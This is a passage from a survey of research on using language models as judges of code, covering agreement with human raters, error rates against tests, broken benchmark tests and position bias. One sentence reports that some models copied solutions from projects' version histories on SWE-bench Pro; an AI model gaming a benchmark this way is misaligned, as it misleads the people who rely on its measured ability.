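GPT-4 also returned a rating of 1 far too often, even though Hugging Face had randomised the order of the answers. The team added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4 that models like it tend to return 1 and asking it to remove this bias. The ratings then leaned towards the second answer, but less strongly, and GPT-4 sometimes returned a 0, which isn't on the scale. With the new prompt, Vicuna dropped from first place to third, behind Koala and OpenAssistant. When Hugging Face counted ratings of 4 and 5 as ties, Vicuna was first again. GPT-4's ratings alone couldn't show which ranking was right.

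In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) used 136 questions from Stack Overflow, which are much closer to what people ask a code assistant. The questions covered debugging, implementation, optimisation and programming concepts. One of four models answered each question, and experts rated the model's answer from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the one the asker had accepted. A 2 or 3 meant that the answer was acceptable, so the user wouldn't have to keep searching.

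Given only the question and the answer, GPT-4 Turbo matched the experts' verdict of acceptable or unacceptable in 78.3% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 71.3%. The experts had the advantage of seeing the accepted answer. When GPT-4 Turbo could see it too, its agreement with them rose to 83.6%, and to 84.4% with instructions to reason step by step. Without the accepted answer, the same instructions lowered its agreement to 73.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest for its own answers but was not the best judge. It matched the experts in 80.9% of cases, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo did with the accepted answer.

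These figures look similar to MT-Bench's 85%, but they come from judgments of single answers, so a judge that accepted everything could also score well if most of the answers were acceptable. The sample is also small. With 136 answers, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about 7 percentage points either way, and the gain from 78.3% to 84.4% is about eight answers. The reported margin of 1.9 points for the 78.3% covers only the variation between ten runs on the same answers.

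### How much the task matters

The same judge can agree with human raters well on one coding task and poorly on another. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks: translating a program into another language, writing a function from a description, and summarising what a piece of code does. They chose 50 examples of each task and collected three answers per example from a pool of 12 code models. Two raters who knew the programming languages used a reference answer to score each of the 450 answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores. GPT-4o scored the answers without the reference. The Pearson correlation between its scores and the human average was 0.79 for translation, 0.57 for writing functions and 0.23 for summaries.

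In a translation task, the original program specifies exactly what the new one should do. The function-writing tasks were harder to judge because the answers had to use other functions from the same software project, which GPT-4o had little information about. METEOR, an old measure that counts words shared by the answer and the reference, did better on these tasks, with a correlation of 0.66. Matching words is usually a poor way to grade code, but much of the work in these tasks was calling the right functions with the right arguments, so a correct answer would share many words with the reference. The best judge model, DeepSeek-V2.5, reached 0.69.

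On summaries, every judge model did worse than ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, which reached 0.47. Some of the disagreement with human raters may have been about what makes a good summary rather than what the code does. In one example, a model summarised a method that goes through the files in a directory, describing every step down to the message the method prints in debug mode. The human raters gave this summary an average of 2.75, because one sentence would have been enough. GPT-4o gave it 5 out of 5 and praised it for leaving nothing out.

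Wang and colleagues also asked the judges to compare pairs of answers. They set the threshold for a human tie so that about a third of the pairs were ties. GPT-4o agreed with the humans on 57% of the translation pairs, 49% of the function pairs and 25% of the summary pairs. Guessing would give 33%. All three results are below the 66% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench with ties included, although GPT-4o is the newer model.

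### What another human would have scored

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans more often than humans agreed with each other, 85% against 81%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person, as an example from Zheng and colleagues' appendix illustrates. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, or 67%, even though it voted exactly as the first two people did.

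If a majority share p of people prefer one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability p. For p = 0.9, this gives 82% for two people and 90% for the judge. In the actual data, the majority vote agreed with individual raters 90% of the time without ties and 81% with ties, which is the most any judge could have achieved on these votes. GPT-4 was 5 points below this maximum without ties and 15 points below with ties. The maximum is slightly too high as a human standard, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

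The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' conclusion that judge models come close to human performance on translation and function writing. They compared each judge with the average of two raters, which is more stable than one rater's scores. If the two raters' scores have a correlation of r, a third rater who is just as reliable should have a correlation with their average of

r / √((1 + r) / 2).

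| Task | GPT-4o and the raters' average | Between the two raters | Expected for a third rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Writing functions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

By this estimate, GPT-4o was fairly close to a human on translation and far from one on the other two tasks.

With more raters, researchers can measure the human standard directly. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. They used three existing datasets: 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, from a study by Crupi and colleagues; 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program) with six ratings each; and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset, they used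 the judge that the original researchers had found best. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but also works for ordered scores and more than two raters.

| What the raters scored | Judge | Judge's alpha | Held-out human's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a summary covers Java code | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| How well a summary covers Python code | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.75 |
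| How well a commit message says what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| How well a commit message says why | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of Java code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Whether Mistral Large appears to beat human performance on readability depends on the standard used. Its 0.28 is higher than the alpha of 0.23 among the nine students but lower than the held-out human's 0.40, although this last difference isn't statistically significant with 124 pieces of code.

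Human raters often disagreed about the same text. When judging how well commit messages described a change, all six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. For 45%, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

On such disputed items, a judge model can appear to outperform human raters solely because of how the items were selected. When all three raters gave different scores for how well a summary covered the code, their alpha was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. But He and colleagues had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which automatically lowers the human figure and not the judge's. To test this effect, they put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human "judge" led the human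 baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, close to GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.43 in each language.

He and colleagues also proposed a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. A judge gets 0 if it is no closer to the human ratings than random scores would be, and 1 if it is as close as the humans are to each other. For example, suppose three raters give an item 5 out of 5, and all five scores are equally common in the dataset. A random score would be 2 points off on average. A judge that gives a 4 is 1 point off, halfway between a random score and the raters' perfect agreement. An item with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 doesn't count, because the raters are further from each other than random scores would be from them. GPT-4 scored 0.87 for judging whether commit messages explain why a change was made and 0.75 for judging whether they describe what changed.

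Newer models didn't reliably improve on these results. On the "why" of commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original GPT-4. Each beat the older judges in at most four of nine comparisons. Two methods that combine scores from several model calls, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, did about as well as a held-out human on readability but much worse on the "why" of commit messages. The newer models might do better with prompts written for them, since He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges. The datasets also don't include judgments of whether a program works, where greater coding ability might help a judge more.

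### Predicting what developers choose

Raters in most of these studies graded answers to someone else's request. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested whether judges could predict which of two answers people chose when the request was their own. They collected about 500 choices in each of three settings: code completions in an editor, edits to selected code, and chat answers on Chatbot Arena. They kept only choices with a clear winner, so guessing would be right half the time.

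In a test of 13 judges, the best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice 68.1% of the time for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. On the same measure, GPT-5 matched the developer's choice 62.7%, 53.4% and 62.3% of the time. GPT-5's overall accuracy, which apparently counts verdicts that changed with the order as wrong, was 54.2%, 40.8% and 51.6%.

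The chat result is surprisingly low, given that GPT-4 had agreed with 87% of voters on the same website in 2023, also without ties, and judges had become more capable since then. But the comparisons were probably harder. Mittal and colleagues kept only coding requests to which both models had replied with code in the same language, which removed easy cases in which one model wrote no code. The 2023 votes also included weak models such as Dolly and LLaMA-13B, which visitors could easily tell apart from GPT-4. If the models in the later votes were closer in quality, agreement would have fallen even with equally good judges.

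Human annotators also found these choices hard to predict. Their majority vote matched the developer's choice in 83.3% of cases for completions, 66.7% for edits and 70.0% for chat. There were only 30 cases per setting, so the 70.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. This result is not good evidence that people predict chat votes better than the best judge does. Unlike the developer, neither annotators nor judges know what the request was for or have to work with the answer. For completions, the researchers kept only cases in which the developer took the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without reading the other.

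Mittal and colleagues looked for qualities that judges and developers valued differently. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers did to thorough explanations and less to details specific to the user's problem. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to the logic of the code and less to how explicit it was. One completion task was to calculate, for each day in a list of stock prices, how many days in a row the price had been no higher than on that day. One suggestion handled every day in the same loop, while the other set the first day's value separately and started the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges with a stable verdict preferred the first suggestion, but the developer chose the second.

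### When human preference is the right standard

If both versions of the stock-price function work, the developer's preference is the right standard, because tests can't determine which version is easier to read and the developer will have to maintain the file. The same is true of the length of an explanation or the style of a commit message. But the preference that counts is the one held by the person or team who will use the answer. Graduate students and hired annotators are substitutes for them, and a judge model that imitates the annotators is one step further away. If a team always writes out special cases and the judge rates compact code higher, the judge's high agreement with annotators elsewhere won't help that team.

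Whether a program works is a matter of fact, so human raters can be wrong about it, for example when they overlook a loop that stops one step early. As a result, a less accurate judge can agree with the raters more often than a more accurate one. Suppose human raters are right about 80% of programs, a judge is right about 95%, and their errors are unrelated. The judge will agree with the raters on 77% of the programs (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). A second judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters will agree with them on 100%, even though it is wrong about four times as many programs as the first.

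Reference solutions reduce this problem by helping raters notice mistakes, and the experts in StackEval had one for every question. Raters can still miss mistakes, because a faulty program can look very much like a correct one. Many requests also call for both kinds of judgment. When an assistant writes a working function to reverse a string but falsely says that it changes the original, one overall preference has to cover the code, the false statement and the style of the answer. Two raters can agree on all the facts and still vote differently because one cares more about the explanation. Asking raters separately whether the code works, whether the explanation is true and which answer they would rather use would show what a judge model gets wrong when it disagrees with them.

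## How judges' verdicts compare with running the code

Developers can check whether code works by running it instead of relying on human raters, so several groups have compared judge models' verdicts with test results. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that GPT-4-turbo approved half of the faulty Java functions it judged. Reasoning models from 2025 are much better at telling working programs from broken ones, but some recent judges reject a large share of correct code.

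### Two ways to be wrong

When a judge says whether a program is correct and a developer also runs the tests, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: "correct" | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Judge: "wrong" | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of failing programs that the judge approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of passing programs that it rejects.

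Both error rates are needed to describe a judge. A judge that approves 80% of programs at random will approve 80% of the wrong ones and reject 20% of the correct ones. If it approves only 10% at random, the rates are 10% and 90%. The two error rates of a judge that guesses add up to 100%, whatever its approval rate, while those of a perfect judge add up to 0%. The sum therefore shows whether a judge can tell working code from faulty code.

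### GPT-4-turbo and seven other judges

Crupi and colleagues took their problems from CoderEval, a benchmark that asks for 230 Java and 230 Python functions, many of which depend on other code such as third-party libraries. Eight models wrote solutions. The same eight then judged all of these and the benchmark's own human-written solutions, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The judges saw a description of the task, the function's signature and one candidate. They had no reference solution, since someone reviewing new code doesn't have one either. The researchers tried four prompts and based their main results on one that tells the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

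On Java, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. The two error rates add up to 78% on Java and 89% on Python, and the Python total isn't far from the 100% expected from guessing.

Approval from such a judge means little. If half of a set of Java functions work, then 59% of the ones GPT-4-turbo approves will work (0.72 / (0.72 + 0.50)). The errors also hide differences between code assistants. If a share p of an assistant's functions work, the judge will approve a share of

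0.72 × p + 0.50 × (1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.22 × p.

An assistant that solves 40% of the problems would appear to solve 59%, and one that solves 60% would appear to solve 63%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to about four. A developer can reverse this calculation to estimate the real rates, but has to measure both error rates first.

The other judges were worse:

| Judge | Kappa, Java | Kappa, Python | Correct human-written Java functions rejected |
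|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 36% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 27% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 42% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 | 25% |

DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the correct Java functions but also 79% of the wrong ones, so the low rejection rates near the bottom of the last column don't indicate skill. Some of the smaller models often gave no verdict, and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave none for 22% of the Python functions. The choice of prompt made little difference to GPT-4-turbo, whose kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 on Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 on Python.

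GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed the tests, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may look less natural to a language model. The human-written functions may also have been harder to judge, because they cover every problem in the set, including ones for which no model wrote a correct function.

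### Why these judges went wrong

The researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of the eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly requested. In 32%, the judge lacked knowledge of a particular object or other surrounding code that the function had to use. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, so the judge was hardly at fault.

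The most common error, behind 33% of false rejections, was criticising statements that weren't in the function or reporting something as missing when it was there. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake when it praised StarChat for slicing that didn't exist. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood what a statement did. Some judges also rejected working code for being slow, although the prompt asked only about correctness.

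Missing context can't explain most of the poor results. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that need nothing beyond the standard library, their findings didn't change.

The researchers also tested whether the judges understood the code when their verdicts were correct. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved and made two new versions of each. They used an automatic tool to introduce a bug in one, and rewrote the other without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Each judge rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half.

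GPT-4-turbo was much better at spotting planted bugs than at spotting the mistakes that models make on their own. A plausible explanation is that a tool that swaps an operator in good code leaves something visibly odd, while a model that misunderstands a task can write a coherent program for the wrong task.

### The same judges on code summaries

Crupi and colleagues also had five of the models judge the 1,163 code summaries that He, Shan and colleagues later reused. GPT-4-turbo was again the best judge, and it did much better than on correctness. These are its alphas against the median of three human ratings, next to the alphas among the human raters:

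| Quality of the summary | GPT-4-turbo, Java | Humans, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Python | Humans, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the code | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Is concise | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Is easy to read and understand | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17 for coverage. CodeLlama 7B and 13B gave almost every Java summary a 4 out of 5 for coverage, which made them useless as judges. The three DeepSeek models failed to rate more than half of the summaries, so the researchers left those models out.

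This result differs from that of Wang, Guo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o agreed with humans far less on summaries than on code. But they compared one overall score, and their raters marked summaries down for being too long. Crupi and colleagues asked about coverage and length separately, and GPT-4-turbo judged coverage better than length. The summaries Crupi and colleagues used also varied widely in quality, which makes it easier to agree on a ranking. Human raters gave GPT-4-turbo's Java summaries an average of 4.68 for coverage, CodeLlama 7B's 2.88, and the original developers' 2.97.

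### Picking the working program out of two

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder and more recent test, with 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The problems come from programming contests between May 2023 and April 2025, and strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers. A judge has to pick the correct answer and can't declare a tie, so guessing gives 50%. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. General-purpose models had to write their own solution before judging.

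The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation, the judge compares two programs for the same problem. In code repair, it sees a faulty program, the error message and two attempted fixes. In test generation, it sees two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and has to say which output is right. Here are the results for seven of the 26 judges:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
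|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Only the first four are reasoning models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges. Working through the code at length evidently helped more than size or training on other people's preferences. Extra training as a judge didn't reliably help reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model built for judging, averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, while QwQ-32B, a general model of the same size, averaged 76.4%.

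Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were the best judges in this comparison, but both date from 2025. Models have become much better at coding since then, and judges built on newer models are probably more accurate too. However, the answers they judge also come from better models, whose mistakes may be harder to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in about 90% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written, but in only 70% to 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Part of this difference may come from harder problems, because each pair needs at least one wrong answer and a stronger model gets fewer easy problems wrong.

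On code generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on the benchmark's easy pairs and 62% on the hard ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90% and 43%. These gaps exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because Jiang and colleagues defined a pair as hard if few of the top judges got it right. The low scores on the hard pairs are therefore partly a result of how the pairs were selected.

Picking the better of two programs is also easier than deciding whether one program works. A judge that would approve both programs can still identify the more carefully written one. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored the wrong program higher in 7%, and tied them in 47%. With ties broken at random, QwQ-32B would pick correctly 69% of the time, compared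 with 77% when it was given both programs together.

Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge chooses from a larger set. In another experiment, each problem had five answers, and the judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct answer to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42% with answers it had written itself.

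Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. The July 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that renaming variables and inserting misleading comments also changed the verdicts of all 26 judges.

### Judges that reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the opposite of the problem GPT-4-turbo had with Java. They combined three sets of short Python problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, into more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. Five judges read the task description and one program at a time, and answered whether the code met the requirement.

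The researchers used three prompts. The simplest asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation after the verdict. The longest asked for a verdict and, if it was no, for an explanation and corrected code. These are the error rates of three judges with the shortest and longest prompts:

| Judge and prompt | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code accepted |
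|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% | 39.6% | 7.7% |

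With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no faulty HumanEval programs, but it rejected almost three quarters of the correct ones. The sum of its error rates rose from 29% to 73%, so it became much worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, as well as more cautious. Mistral Small 3.1, an open model, instead became less cautious when it had to explain its verdicts. It rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs (31% instead of 36%) and accepted more faulty ones (15% instead of 7%).

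In all three prompts the verdict came before the explanation, so the text of the explanation couldn't affect it. The instruction itself changed the verdict. Asking the judge to describe and repair faults may suggest that there are faults to find. These results therefore don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the judges gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the judge claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the description. Another 13% were false claims about boundary conditions, such as that `<` should have been `≤`, and in 12% the judge misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

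Some of the judges' explanations contradicted their verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such cases and found 61 among GPT-4o's own replies. In 93% of these, it had rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did the reverse, approving the code and then listing faults. A script that collects only the yes or no would miss both kinds of contradiction.

Even when a judge was right to reject a program, its explanation could be misleading. With the longest prompt, the explanations matched the symptom of the bug in at least 91% of cases, but the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the judge and the problem set. The symptom is easy to match when it is as general as "incorrect output".

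To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen tested the code whenever a judge rejected it and offered a fix. Their program ran both the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the fix gave the same results or worse ones, the program changed the verdict to yes. On MBPP, this lowered the five judges' average false rejection rate from 69% to 29% and raised false acceptances only slightly. But the method relies on the benchmark's tests, and a developer who already has good tests for a program can run them and has less need for a judge's opinion on whether it works.

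### What makes a judge lenient or strict

GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions in CoderEval, while GPT-4o accepted almost none of the faulty programs in HumanEval and MBPP. The judges, the languages and the kinds of bugs all differed. Most of Jin and Chen's faulty HumanEval and MBPP programs are correct solutions with a planted bug, much like the altered functions that GPT-4-turbo also caught. The wrong functions in CoderEval are mostly a model's failed attempts to write correct code. A developer who measures a judge's false acceptance rate on planted bugs will probably underestimate the rate in real use.

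Missing information can make a judge too lenient or too strict. If the judge isn't told that a function must use a certain object, it may accept code that doesn't use it. If the code calls a function unfamiliar to the judge, it may reject code that works. When a task description is vague, the judge may look lenient because the tests check a detail that the description omits, or strict because it adds a requirement that the tests don't check. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of their "correct" solutions reflect only one of several reasonable readings of the task.

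False rejections distort the result more when most of an assistant's programs work, and false acceptances distort it more when most fail. Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs like those in HumanEval, and 90 of them work. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o would reject about 66 of the 90, giving a pass rate of 24%. Someone who wants to catch every bug before a release might tolerate that, but it would make the judge useless for measuring a good assistant.

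A reference solution can also make a judge stricter. For Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, six AI systems had to fill in missing functions in the code behind research papers on language models. The researchers ran unit tests on the results, and had both humans and a judge model sort them into three groups: completely correct, right idea but faulty implementation, and wrong idea. The judge saw the original code as a reference. There were 28 tasks, and the percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of functions:

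| System | Passed the tests | Completely correct, according to humans | Completely correct, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| OpenHands agent with GPT-4o | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenHands agent with GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| OpenHands agent with o4-mini | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Total out of 168 | 61 | 52 | 31 |

The judge approved half as many functions as passed the tests. Yan and colleagues think it looked for similarity to the reference solution and failed to recognise other correct ones. Where the humans and the judge disagreed, the humans had nearly always called the function correct and the judge had not. But the judge was also told to consider edge cases and unexpected inputs, and each function had only about three tests, so some functions that passed may have been faulty. Yan and colleagues also report that the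 humans sometimes gave unfamiliar but plausible code credit for the right idea even though it produced wrong output.

The choice of grader affects which system looks better. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini passed the tests equally often, but the judge approved two of GPT-4.1's functions and seven of o4-mini's. With only 28 tasks, small differences between systems mean little, but the judge was clearly stricter than the tests overall.

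### When the tests are wrong

All of these error rates depend on the tests being right. Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval's tests before using the benchmark and removed 86 of its 460 problems. In 59 of these, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. In nine Java problems, a function with an empty body passed. In another 17 Java problems and one Python problem, a function that only returned a fixed value, such as `null` or 0, passed.

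Tests like these make accurate judges look worse than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 programs work, and the tests catch only 45 of the 50 faulty ones. A perfect judge would also reject the other five, but the comparison would count those as false rejections, giving the judge a false rejection rate of 9% (5 of the 55 programs that passed the tests). If the tests instead caught every faulty program but wrongly failed five working ones, the perfect judge would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 9%.

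The checks on CoderEval removed only the most obvious failures. A test that catches an empty function can still miss one that breaks on negative numbers. The many extra tests in HumanEval+ exposed faults of this kind that the original HumanEval had missed. Crupi and colleagues also found a few false rejections in which the judge was right and the tests had passed a faulty function. Bad tests probably don't explain most of GPT-4-turbo's false acceptances, though. For a perfect judge to have a false-acceptance rate of 50%, half of the functions that failed the tests would have to be correct.

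Tests that reject correct code are a serious problem in benchmarks built from real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent writes patches for 500 issues from 12 open-source projects, and tests determine whether each patch passes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). The best models solved around 80% of the problems by then, so a large share of the rest may be unsolvable because of faulty tests.

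OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI then reviewed the tasks, found that about 30% were too strict, too vague or misleading, and withdrew its recommendation. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Tests can't detect this copying because a copied solution also passes.

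### What passing the tests leaves out

Even sound tests check only part of what a software project has to consider before it accepts a change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three projects review AI-written patches for their own projects. (Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code.) They did not know who or what had written the patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

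The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this rate as the most that any author could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%.

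The maintainers turned down some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They turned down others because the code was poor quality, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. METR's *Research Update* (2025), on an earlier and smaller study, lists other reasons a project might refuse a working patch, including missing documentation, too few new tests and bad formatting.

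The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers can normally revise a patch after a review, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. However, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR believes that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may write cleaner code. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a patch is ready to use because it passes the tests.

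METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which looked at problems that models often failed and counted every faulty test. A test can be too strict even when the patch it rejects is bad for other reasons. With only 27 issues, the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 18%.

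Tests also don't check any explanation that comes with the code, and they rarely reveal security holes. Suppose a function looks up a user by inserting the name directly into a database query. It will return the right record for ordinary names like "Alice" and pass. But an attacker who types a piece of query language instead of a name may be able to read the whole table. A test would expose the hole only if its writer thought of the attack and included such an input. A judge model might recognise the pattern by reading the code, although the error rates above give no reason to rely on it.

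Benchmark designers have begun to grade some of these qualities directly. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks and listing what they would check before accepting a patch. The lists cover whether the code behaves correctly and whether it breaks existing features, but the aim is to judge whether a maintainer would accept the change. A patch can pass its tests and still fail this standard if it changes unrelated files, or if its new tests wouldn't catch the same bug if it returned.

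## How the order of answers changes the verdict

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and it can be strong enough to decide the result. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B's answers to the 80 Vicuna questions with its own. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answers came first and 66 when they came second.

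### Measuring the effect of a swap

To measure position bias, researchers run every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, and count how often the verdict changes. For N questions, the conflict rate is

conflict rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[v_i(A, B) ≠ v_i(B, A)],

where v_i(A, B) is the verdict on question i when assistant A's answer comes first. The bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. A verdict here names the winning assistant, not the position, so a judge that always picks the first answer has a conflict rate of 100%.

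Wang and colleagues tested two judges on two pairs of assistants:

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

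GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second, even though their prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment. Hugging Face had little more success when it asked GPT-4 to remove its own bias.

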